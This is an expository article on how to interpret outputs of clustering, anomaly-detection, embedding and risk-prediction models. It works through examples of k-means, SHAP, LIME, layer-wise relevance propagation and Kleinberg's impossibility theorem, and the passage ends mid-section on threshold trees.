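# Interpreting the outputs of unsupervised and predictive machine learning models

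## What these models produce and what it means to interpret it

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to data instead of writing the rules by hand. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful to billions, that turns a description of a case into an output. Doctors use such outputs to estimate who will fall ill, factories to pick out faulty parts, and astronomers to sort stars by chemical composition. These models all rely on correlations in the data. Their designers choose the data and the fitting procedure but do not specify the correlations, and often do not know which ones the finished model uses. Interpreting an output means finding out which correlations produced it and how reliable they are.

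A predictive model is fitted to past cases with known outcomes. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with data on 270 patients. Each patient has 13 features (measured properties such as age or type of chest pain) and a label (the known outcome), which here is whether the patient had heart disease. The fitting procedure looks for a function from features to label that keeps the loss small, where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the actual outcomes. A doctor can then enter the features of a new patient whose condition is unknown and get back either a class (disease present or absent) or a probability, which is called a risk score.

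An unsupervised model gets the features and no labels. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, define the field by that absence: with no outcome to aim at, the procedure can only look for structure in the features themselves. A clustering method returns groups, so that patient 12 belongs with patients 40 and 77. An anomaly detector returns a score for how unlike the normal training data an input is. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examine a very simple detector, which stores pictures of faultless products and scores a new picture by its squared distance, pixel by pixel, from the nearest stored ones. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums and was in fact reading its questioner's posture; the name now stands for right outputs reached through irrelevant features.)

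Other unsupervised models return a representation, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands in for the input. People compare two lists to see how similar two images or sentences are, or feed the lists into another model, but rarely read them directly. Kauffmann and colleagues worry mainly that a flaw in the representation can pass into everything that others build on it.

### Where large pre-trained models belong

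Large language models begin with self-supervised pre-training, and sources disagree on whether this counts as unsupervised learning. The procedure hides a word in a text, or cuts the text off, and adjusts the model to better predict the missing word, using the original text as the right answer. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, list this as a third approach beside supervised and unsupervised learning. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) treats it as a special case of unsupervised learning because no person annotates the data. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) also classifies it as unsupervised learning, and mentions a wider definition under which the two are the same.

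Whether pre-training counts as unsupervised is mostly a question of terminology. For interpretation, it belongs with the unsupervised methods because nobody told the model which distinctions were worth drawing. The only known correct answers are for the prediction task itself. We can measure how often the model correctly predicts a hidden word, but that doesn't tell us whether the representation it learned is useful for sorting X-rays or job applications.

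Some models count as either predictive or unsupervised, depending on which of their outputs someone is reading. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories, with diagnoses in place of words. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, was trained on the records of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large research cohort, to predict the next diagnosis and the time until it occurs. The training signal comes from the records themselves, just as a language model's comes from text. Delphi-2M gives users risk scores for more than 1,000 diseases, but it also represents each history internally as a list of 120 numbers, an embedding like any other.

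### Checking predictions and checking clusters

A risk score can be checked against what later happens. Shmatko and colleagues held back a fifth of their participants and compared Delphi-2M's scores for them with the diagnoses that followed. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to get the disease had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average across diseases was about 0.76, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. They also ran the model unchanged on the registry data of 1.9 million Danes. For diabetes, a single blood marker that doctors already use predicted better than the model. None of these tests required understanding how Delphi-2M works internally.

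Such a check measures how often a model is right but doesn't show what its right answers are based on. Clustering lacks even this check because, as Hofmeyr (2026) notes in *ClusBench*, a person with a clustering task in practice has no "ground truth" to compare the result with. Statisticians have developed several substitutes, but none serves the same purpose.

One way to evaluate a clustering is to score its own shape, for instance how tight the groups are and how far apart they lie. But clusters may be round, stretched, curved or intertwined, and a score that rewards tight round groups will favour methods that look for them. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) likewise notes that anyone who adopts such an index has already assumed what type of clustering is wanted. Computer scientists have also proved that no clustering method can meet a short list of reasonable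 demands at once.

Another substitute is to take labelled data, hide the labels, cluster the data, and check whether the clusters match the labels. This works only if the classes people care about form clusters in the data, and they may not. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, gives the example of an attitude survey. Male and female are real categories, but men and women may answer so similarly that no grouping of the answers would recover them. For this reason, Hofmeyr, who started with nearly 250 labelled data sets, had to filter out those whose classes no sensible clustering method could be expected to find.

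Chang and colleagues instead recommend repeating the analysis with other methods, settings and ways of cleaning the data, and trusting the results that recur. This guards against flukes but not against a defect in the data that every run shares. A grouping by hospital scanner, for example, would also recur.

People can test a clustering only by testing a claim that someone has attached to it, because the grouping alone is neither true nor false. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes "realist" aims, where researchers hope to discover groups that exist independently of the analysis, from "constructive" aims, where they want to divide the data for a practical purpose. A shop that divides its customers into five segments can check whether the segments help it sell. A biologist who interprets clusters of specimens as species can look for evidence of interbreeding. Both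 tests use evidence from outside the clustering.

### Four points and two groupings

A small example that can be worked by hand is the easiest way to see how much a grouping depends on the analyst's choices. Four patients are described by two features: the number of earlier hospital admissions, and how long the symptoms have lasted, in fortnights. Their values are (0,0), (0,2), (3,0) and (3,2). The analyst divides them into two groups using k-means, probably the best-known clustering method. K-means places a centre in the middle of each group and adds up the squared distances from the patients to their own centre. The best grouping, by this measure, is the one with the smallest total.

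Splitting the patients by admissions gives the groups (0,0) with (0,2) and (3,0) with (3,2), whose centres are (0,1) and (3,1). Each patient is at distance 1 from their group's centre, so the cost, which is the sum of the squared distances, is 4. Splitting them by duration gives the centres (1.5,0) and (1.5,2). Each patient is then 1.5 from their centre, so the cost is 4 × 2.25 = 9. The other five ways to divide the four patients into two groups have costs of about 8.67 or 13, so the split by admissions has the lowest cost.

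If we record the duration in weeks instead, the patients become (0,0), (0,4), (3,0) and (3,4), though nothing about them has changed. The method now groups them by duration, because that split still has a total squared distance of 9 from the centres. The split by admissions puts every patient 2 away from a centre, for a total of 16, and the other five splits have totals above 16.

| Grouping | Cost with duration in fortnights | Cost with duration in weeks |
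|---|---|---|
| By admissions | 4 | 16 |
| By duration | 9 | 9 |

Standardising the features, which means rescaling them so that both have the same spread, removes the dependence on units. Here, though, it places the four patients at the corners of a square, so the two groupings score exactly the same and the method has no basis for choosing between them. Standardising also changes how much weight each feature gets. Hennig describes a questionnaire on which nearly everybody gave middling answers to some items, perhaps because they found them dull. Rescaling would give those items as much weight as the ones on which people really differed.

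The same thing happens with real data, and in less obvious places than the unit of measurement. Hennig describes a study of social classes in which he and a co-author used data on people's savings. They wanted the difference between $20,000 and $40,000 to count about as much as the difference between $2 million and $4 million, so they took logarithms. Because some people have no savings and zero has no logarithm, they first had to add a constant. Adding 1 would create a wide gap between people with nothing and people with a little, and many clustering methods would then put the people with nothing in a class of their own, whatever their other features. The researchers added 50 instead, based on a judgement about society that having no savings is not so different from having a few hundred dollars.

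### Explain, anticipate, monitor

People who ask for an interpretable model may want any of three things. They may want to *explain* an output, such as why a patient scored 0.8 or landed in a particular group. They may want to *anticipate*, before anyone relies on the model, which correlations it will pick up. Or they may want to *monitor* the model in use, so that someone would notice if the data changed.

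For the four patients, all three questions have answers. The weekly version grouped them by duration because squared distances along that feature were the largest. Anyone who knows the k-means objective could have foreseen that a feature in small units would dominate, because its numbers are larger. The third answer is more worrying, because the groups can change without warning. If a hospital's record system switched from fortnights to weeks in a routine update, the groups would change but no error message would appear, and no accuracy figure could drop because there was never a right answer.

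Larger models make each of these harder, though to different degrees. Nobody has a rule as simple as "large numbers dominate" for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, but Kauffmann and colleagues did find some regularity. In the models they inspected, the choice of cue depended a good deal on the learning method as well as the data, which gives designers something to reason from in advance. They also found that flawed strategies pass the usual tests and come to light only after deployment, when the data differ from the training data (a distribution shift). With a predictive model, outcomes eventually expose the damage, but for a ten-year forecast that takes ten years.

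Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an engineer may be able to explain every output afterward but have had no way to predict the faulty ones. A hospital that tracks its error rate may detect a failure within a week and have no idea what caused it.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that auditing a model is different from inferring something about the phenomenon. For example, a faithful explanation, one that reports what the model in fact uses, might show that a certain blood value raised the predicted risk of a disease. Concluding from this that the blood value has something to do with the disease confuses the two tasks. Researchers often know that their analysis describes only the model, but write as though it also described the world. This step was easier to defend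 in older statistical practice because scientists built each part of a model to represent something, such as a growth rate, whereas the individual parameters of a machine learning model represent nothing in particular.

The four patients show how wide the gap can be. "The method grouped them by duration because duration was in weeks" is a complete and faithful explanation, but it contains no medical information. Shmatko and colleagues applied explanation methods to Delphi-2M and found groups of diseases that tend to occur together, which may well reflect human biology. With the same methods, they also found biases that the model had picked up from its training data, which came from who joined the UK Biobank and how clinics recorded them. Distinguishing biological patterns from these biases requires more than the explanation method. It takes other data, an experiment, or knowledge of how the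 records were made.

### Where opacity comes from, and who is asking

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning systems to three sources. The first is secrecy, because companies and state agencies hide how their models work, either to protect a business or to keep people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, because reading code and statistics is a specialist skill that most of the people affected by a model have not learned. The third is the scale and workings of the algorithm itself, which handles more features at once, in more complicated combinations, than human reasoning can follow.

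The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the code ends secrecy but doesn't help a reader who cannot program, and teaching people to program doesn't solve the problem of scale. The heart-disease data of Wright and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale well because they are small and not secret. A single decision tree on two of the features is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that a patient could follow. Single trees tend to predict rather poorly, so practitioners average many of them, growing each on a random resample of the patients and choosing each question from a small random set of features. This often improves the predictions drastically, but it leaves no single path to follow, even for an expert who can read the code.

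Different people also need different things from an explanation. Designers want to find faults before release, so they need to know what the model relies on across many cases. A doctor has to decide whether to act on one patient's score. A regulator wants grounds for approving a system and some assurance that it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. Patients who contest a decision want to know whether the data about them were correct and what would have changed the result. Researchers want to learn something about the disease. A full list of Delphi-2M's 2.2 million parameters would describe the model exactly but wouldn't help any of these people. Sociologists argue that even what counts as an explanation depends on the setting in which someone asks for one.

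## How explanation methods trace an output back to the data

Most explanation methods compute an attribution, which gives each input feature a positive or negative share of one output. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because they compute it after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. The arithmetic differs between risk scores, clusters, similarities and anomaly scores, but the attribution always depends on a point of comparison, and choosing a different one can change the attribution completely.

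### Shapley values

Suppose a model uses two features to give a patient a risk score of 50. The score would be 10, the average for all patients, if neither feature were known, 30 if only the first were known, and 20 if only the second were known. Together the two features raise the score by 40 points, and an attribution divides those 40 points between them.

Each feature's share of the increase depends on the order in which the features are added. If the first feature is added first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the second then adds 20. If the second is added first, it adds only 10, and the first then adds 30. Averaging over both orders gives the first feature (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 and the second (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, which sum to the total increase of 40.

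These averages are Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. For *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those features are known. The right-hand bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The left-hand bracket is the chance that exactly the features in S come before *i* in a random order (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half.

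*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists four conditions for the shares. They must add up to the total. Features that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output must get nothing. When two models are summed, each feature's share must equal the sum of its shares in the separate models. Shapley proved that only this formula meets all four conditions. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it applies only once someone has decided what v(S) means for a real model.

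Even in the small example, the formula discards some information. The features add 20 and 10 points on their own, but 40 together. The extra 10 comes from their interaction, and the formula gives half of it to each feature. A model with no interaction, which added 25 points for one feature and 15 for the other, would get the same attribution.

### How SHAP fills in the missing features

Calculating the values exactly requires an output for every possible set of known features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The 13 features of the heart-disease data give 8,192 sets, and 30 features would give more than a billion. A more basic obstacle is that most models cannot score a patient whose age is blank.

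In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a method called SHAP to avoid both problems. They define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known feature values. This average is hard to estimate, so programs usually treat the features as independent of each other. To estimate v(S) when only age is known, a program might combine this patient's age with the other twelve values from each of a hundred other people, run the model on the hundred composite patients, and average the results.

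Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, also avoids going through every set. It fits a linear regression to the outputs for a sample of sets, with one coefficient per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values if the regression covered all the sets and used particular weights, which favour very small and very large sets. With four features, for example, a set of one or three counts twice as much as a set of two. A sample gives only an estimate, which improves as the sample grows. For decision trees and averages of many trees, a later method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

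### Compared with whom?

The people whose values fill the blanks are the reference data, and their influence is easiest to see in a linear model. If the features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. For example, if a model adds half a point of risk per year of age, a 60-year-old's SHAP value for age is +10 when the reference group's average age is 40 and −10 when it is 80, even though the model and the patient's score are the same. The value changes because it measures how much the patient's age raises or lowers their predicted risk relative to the reference group.

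The reference can also determine which feature gets the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. Two different attributions are correct, depending on the reference. Against a reference of (0,0), each feature gets one half, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Against a reference of (1,0), the first feature gets nothing because its value is unchanged, and the second gets all the credit.

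When features are correlated, mixing one person's values with another's can produce patients who could not exist, such as a newborn who has smoked for forty years, and the training data doesn't determine how the model treats them. Filling in missing values only with ones that fit the known values avoids this, but it changes what the attribution means. Suppose a credit model uses only income, in a town where postcode and income match perfectly, and an applicant's income adds 10 points to their score. The first method attributes 10 points to income and 0 to postcode, because changing the postcode alone doesn't change the score. The second attributes 5 to each, because the postcode alone is enough to infer the income.

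Researchers disagree about whether to use free mixing or consistent filling. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend free mixing for almost every purpose because, they argue, consistent filling confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that free mixing tests the model on impossible cases and can inflate the shares of closely correlated features. Free mixing seems better for an auditor who wants to know which columns a program reads, while consistent filling is more informative for someone who wants to know whether scores follow postcodes, directly or indirectly. A chart of SHAP values is hard to interpret unless it specifies the method and the reference data.

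SHAP measures how far each feature moved an output from the average output for a chosen group. It leaves out interactions between features, and it does not predict what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world.

### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which uses a simple model to imitate a complex one near a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, such as a text with some words deleted or a photograph with some patches blanked out, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a readable model, often a short linear formula, to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original case. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) justifies this approach on the grounds that a readable model may closely match a complex one around one case even if it fails to match it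 everywhere.

Kernel SHAP fits the same type of formula as LIME and differs mainly in its weights. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, so its shares may not add up to the output. Its explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model predicts high risk for both very low and very high blood pressure. Close to a patient with low pressure, the fitted line slopes downwards, so higher pressure appears protective. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to include both extremes, the slope may disappear, making blood pressure seem irrelevant. LIME shows which features matter for modest changes to the case being explained. It leaves out the model's behaviour outside the neighbourhood, whose size the analyst has to choose.

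A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, and does not assign each feature a share of the output. For instance, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation to help people understand automated decisions, contest them, or get a different result in future.

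A decision often has more than one counterfactual. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a score of 40 or more, including the patient who scored 50. Without the first feature the score would be 20, and without the second it would be 30, so removing either would change the decision. Neither counterfactual shows that the first feature contributed more. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the person can make the change or whether making it would alter other features.

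### Passing the output back through a network

SHAP and LIME can explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses the inside of a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it then passes on zero if the sum is negative. LRP, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), starts from the output and works backwards. It divides each unit's share of the output, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The total stays the same in every layer, so the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output.

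A small network with two inputs, 2 and 1, and two middle units shows the calculation. Unit A adds the first input to twice the second, giving 2 + 2 = 4. Unit B subtracts the second input from twice the first, giving 4 − 1 = 3. The output is A plus twice B, or 4 + 6 = 10.

Going backwards, A receives 4 of the 10 points and B receives 6. The two inputs contributed equally to A, so each gets 2 points from it. B's total of 3 came from +4 and −1, so the first input gets 4/3 of B's 6 points, or 8, and the second gets −1/3 of them, or −2. Altogether, the first input has 10 points and the second has 0. This matches the network's behavior, since setting the second input to 0 would leave the output at 10.

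Conservation alone does not guarantee this result. Practitioners often use rules that favour positive contributions, and the most extreme version ignores negative ones altogether. Under that version, all 6 of B's points go to the first input, and the totals are 8 and 2. These still add up to 10, but the second input gets credit even though removing it changes nothing. Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a division can conserve the total without being unique or meaningful. In their counterexample, the rule ignores the signs of the contributions, so every input seems to support the decision. Sarpong and Commey note that some rules can assign relevance even to an input that has no effect on the function.

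LRP is attractive because it is fast. One forward pass and one backward pass produce a share for every pixel of an image, while SHAP may need thousands of runs. LRP shows how the contributions inside this network combined to produce the score, but it doesn't test what would happen if an input changed. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as comparing each unit's activity with zero, a baseline that is easy to overlook. In an image where zero means black, a value of zero is not the same as having no information.

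### Why a case belongs to its cluster

A cluster assignment is only a group name, so the analyst has to turn it into a number before dividing it among the features. Because k-means assigns each patient to the nearest centre, a natural quantity to explain is the squared distance to another cluster's centre minus the squared distance to the patient's own. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each feature, so this difference splits exactly by feature.

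The patient at (0,0) in the earlier example, who has no previous admissions and whose symptoms have just begun, shows the effect of changing from fortnights to weeks.

| Duration recorded in | Own centre | Rival centre | Share of admissions | Share of duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | (0,1) | (3,1) | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 9 |
| Weeks | (1.5,0) | (1.5,4) | 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 | 16 |

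With duration measured in fortnights, the attribution goes entirely to admissions, by 9 to 0. Measuring it in weeks shifts the attribution entirely to duration, by 16 to 0. Both attributions are exact, but neither shows that the unit made the difference. This is because the calculation takes the cluster centres as given, and the change of unit affected where k-means placed them.

*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to many clusters and to more complicated methods. It rewrites the clustering as a neural network that makes exactly the same assignments, so that LRP can run on it. This takes no further training, because the centres already determine all the weights.

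For k-means the network has two layers. The first has one unit for each rival cluster, which takes the patient's squared distance to the rival centre and subtracts the squared distance to the centre of the cluster being explained. The squares of the patient's values cancel, leaving a weighted sum plus a constant, which is what a network unit computes. For the fortnightly grouping the unit calculates 9 − 6 × admissions. The second layer outputs the smallest of these differences. If it is positive, every rival centre is farther away and the patient belongs to the cluster. The formula also gives the counterfactual that, with the centres fixed, this patient would change groups above 1.5 admissions but not with any change in duration.

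LRP then passes the smallest difference back to the rival clusters, and from there to the features. When there are only two clusters, the result is the same as the direct split in the table. Kauffmann and colleagues proved that it also equals the Shapley values if the reference is the midpoint between the two centres. That reference is sensible because a patient there would be equally close to both.

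With more than two clusters, the analyst has to choose how much weight to give each rival cluster. For example, a third group might have its centre at (0,5), with duration measured in fortnights. In squared distance, the patient at (0,0) is 24 farther from this centre than from their own, compared with 9 farther for the centre at (3,1). The smaller difference, 9, is the total to divide between the features. If the nearest rival has all the weight, admissions receive all 9. If both rivals have equal weight, admissions and duration receive 4.5 each, because duration separates the patient from the third group. The researchers recommend a compromise that gives nearer rivals more weight, with the typical size of the score determining how much more. If that typical size is 9, admissions receive about 7.6 and duration about 1.4. The cluster assignment is the same in all three cases.

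Each of these networks tests membership in just one cluster, so a full rewriting needs one network per cluster. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) notes this and applies the method to groups of stock-market correlations.

The same idea works for kernel k-means, a variant that can find curved clusters. The rewritten version represents each cluster by several representative data points instead of a single centre. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes this model's backward pass, which finds the most relevant rival clusters, then the most relevant representatives, and finally the features. If the clustering runs on embeddings, the analyst can attach the network that produced them and continue the pass back to pixels or words.

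Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 online newsgroups and traced the cluster assignments back to individual words. The clusters agreed poorly with the newsgroup labels, scoring 32% on a standard index of agreement. But the tracing showed that two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster because both mentioned "version" and related computing terms. The researchers argue that the clusters were more reasonable than one would infer from the score. The few messages they display illustrate this well but cannot establish it for the whole collection.

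Some clustering methods, including those that repeatedly merge small groups, have no exact equivalent of this kind. For these, the researchers adjust a kernel k-means network until it reproduces the cluster boundaries, then explain that network instead. They warn that this substitution can introduce or remove a Clever Hans effect. Even an exact rewriting explains only why a case is in one cluster and not another. It doesn't show whether the clusters correspond to anything outside the data.

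### Why two inputs look alike to a model

An embedding has no single output to divide among the input features, but comparing two embeddings produces one number that can be divided. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) presents BiLRP, a method for explaining the dot product, a common measure of similarity that multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. Because this score depends on both inputs at once, BiLRP divides it among pairs of features, one from each input.

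For example, a linear model might represent a text by two numbers: how often it mentions any vehicle, and how often it mentions a lorry. A text containing "car" once and "lorry" twice is represented as (3,2), and a text containing "car" twice and "lorry" once as (3,1). Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11, which divides among the word pairs as follows.

| | "car" in the second text | "lorry" in the second text |
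|---|---|---|
| "car" in the first text | 2 | 1 |
| "lorry" in the first text | 4 | 4 |

The pair "lorry" and "lorry" gets 2 points from the vehicle count and 2 from the lorry count. The pair "lorry" in the first text and "car" in the second gets 4 points because both words add to the vehicle count. A list of the words the texts share would not include this pair.

For a deep network, BiLRP runs ordinary LRP once for every number in each input's embedding. It then multiplies the resulting shares pair by pair and adds up the products. An embedding of 120 numbers therefore takes 240 runs, which is far less computation than following every pair of units through every layer. The final shares add up exactly to the similarity only if the network's units replace negative sums with zero and add no constants. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes BiLRP as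 essentially a linear approximation of the network's computations, and reports that researchers now also apply it to models that embed text.

To check whether BiLRP's explanations were faithful, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand, so that they knew the correct explanation, and trained a network to reproduce the rule exactly. BiLRP recovered the explanation better when its propagation rules favoured positive contributions. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a network that copies a known rule. For an ordinary pre-trained model, there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

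The number of pixel pairs is a practical limit. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pairs. In their study of the Clever Hans effect, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find medical images that a model matched by their printed annotations. They merged pixels into patches and left out contributions close to zero, so a similarity that rested on many weak links would be hard to see in the resulting picture.

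BiLRP identifies which parts of two inputs make a model treat them as similar. It works on one pair at a time and does not explain what each number in the embedding represents. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, try to explain those numbers.

### Reading an anomaly score in pixels and frequencies

The simple detector of faulty products from the previous section scores a picture by its squared distance from stored pictures of good products. This is again a sum, with one term per pixel. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, showed that several apparently different detectors have a similar structure. They may first extract features from the input, then measure its distance from a template, and in some cases combine several distances. The template can be a stored example, a fixed point, or a reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network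 that compresses an input and rebuilds it.

The explanation works backwards from the score. It first divides the score among the templates, with most going to the nearest ones, and then divides each template's share among the pixels. For an autoencoder, the researchers treat the reconstruction as fixed, so the result shows where the picture differs from its reconstruction, but not why the network reconstructed it that way.

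A pixel map shows where an image is unusual but not how. The map could look the same whether a patch of wood is too dark overall or has a slightly different grain. Frequencies distinguish these cases because low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness and high frequencies describe fine detail from one pixel to the next.

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to explain an existing model's predictions in terms of frequencies without retraining it. The method adds two steps before the model. The first converts the input into frequencies and the second converts it back, so the model receives the same input and makes the same predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can then trace relevance one step further back, from the input to its frequencies, without changing the total.

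They demonstrated this on a network that classifies the speaker's sex from a voice recording. In the original explanation, relevance was spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording, which gave no clue to how the network classified the speaker. When the explanation was expressed in frequencies, relevance was concentrated between 180 and 200 hertz, a range typical of female voices, and on the overtones of that range.

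Kauffmann and colleagues adapted the technique to their anomaly detector and split the score among combinations of pixel and frequency. For example, if a two-pixel picture differs from the nearest normal picture by 3 and 1, its score is 3² + 1² = 10. The differences (3, 1) are the sum of a broad part, (2, 2), in which both pixels are brighter, and a fine part, (1, −1), in which one is brighter and the other darker. Each entry in the table is the pixel's whole difference multiplied by its value in that part.

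| | Broad part | Fine part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The row totals are the ordinary pixel map, and the column totals show how much of the score comes from each frequency. An inspector could see from the column totals that 8 of the 10 points come from overall brightness. The −1 means that the fine part opposes the overall difference at the second pixel, which neither set of totals shows.

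Other methods produce similar explanations. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) builds on integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The paper proves that its approach gives the same result as an added layer when the signal is converted into frequencies in the standard way. Another approach masks parts of the signal and measures how the output changes. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that one such method, FreqRISE, needs many samples and often gives noisy maps. A successor called FLEXtime avoids these problems, but identifies only which frequencies mattered, not when they occurred.

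The added layer shows where an input differs from the normal examples and on what scale. The analyst still chooses the conversion, and a different one would divide the same score differently. A large high-frequency share can mean that a detector is relying on noise, but it can also come from a real defect with fine detail, such as a hairline crack, and it takes someone who knows the product to tell which.

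## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can cover every method of a given type, including methods not yet invented. Its conclusions are guaranteed to apply to real models only if those models meet its assumptions. For outputs without labels, the oldest of such proofs concerns whether there is a single correct output to explain.

### Three demands on a clustering method

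*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no rule that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping can meet three demands at once. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) gives these demands in plain words. Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the grouping unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances. Consistency means that the grouping stays the same if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart.

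A short argument shows that richness, consistency and scale-invariance conflict. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put every point in its own group. All the distances are then between groups, so by consistency the method must still separate every point if any distances grow. Any other data set with the same number of points can have its distances multiplied by a number large enough that each one exceeds its counterpart in the first set. The method must then separate every point, and by scale-invariance it must also do so at the original distances. It therefore always puts every point in its own group, which violates richness.

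Giving up one demand can lead to odd behaviour. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online exposition of the result, uses a rule that joins two points if the distance between them is at most a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data. Suppose the fraction is one half and three points are all 1 apart. No pair is close enough to join, so each point is its own group. If two of the points move to 2 apart and the other distances stay the same, the limit rises to 1. The other two pairs then join, which puts all three points in one group, including the two that moved apart.

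K-means fails richness because the analyst fixes the number of groups in advance. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that relaxing richness to allow for this is not enough, because k-means also violates consistency. If eight patients are all at distance 1 from each other and a ninth is at distance 1.1 from all of them, the best two groups are the eight and the one. Suppose the eight then draw together into two tight clumps of four, with the clumps still 1 apart. The only distances that change are within a group, and they all shrink. But k-means now puts the ninth patient with one of the clumps and makes the other clump its own group, because the sum of squared distances to the group centres is then about 1, compared with 2 for the old grouping.

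Few people would call this a mistake, since the eight patients now form two clumps. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) attributes the contradiction to this feature of consistency, which lets new clusters form inside old ones but requires the method to keep the old grouping. Some methods do meet a weaker list of requirements, under which a method need not be able to put every point in its own group, and old groups may split further after such a change. K-means still fails, because it merged the ninth patient with half of another group. Clustering can still be useful, but the theorem means that anyone who picks a method also picks which reasonable requirement to give up.

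### Right for a purpose

Even if no clustering method is right for all data, a clustering may still be right for a particular purpose, as with Hennig's constructive aims. The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. For example, two groups of pet photographs might separate cats from dogs, while four might separate breeds.

Clustering can reveal more than the analyst's own assumptions, contrary to one objection to this pragmatic view. An analyst could invent a distance measure that produces any grouping they like, but other researchers can usually spot a contrived measure, and the few measures in common use leave far fewer groupings to choose from. Some of those groupings also support predictions about things the analyst never put into the data.

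Such predictions make severe testing possible, an idea from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. A claim is supported only if it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Running k-means is not a severe test of whether groups exist, because it returns two groups whenever someone asks for two, even when the data have none. To test a proposed division of cancer patients into subtypes, researchers can compare how long the patients in each group survive. They can also cluster half the patients, train a classifier on the result, and check whether it predicts the groups in the other half. The survival test seems more severe, because groups that only reflect which hospital scanner was used could easily pass the classifier test. But those groups could also differ in survival if one of the scanners is in a hospital that treats sicker patients.

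### What readable rules cost

After choosing a clustering, people may want to describe it in rules that others can follow. A threshold tree, a decision tree that tests one feature at a time, provides such rules. For the four patients grouped by admissions, it only needs to test whether a patient has had more than one earlier admission.

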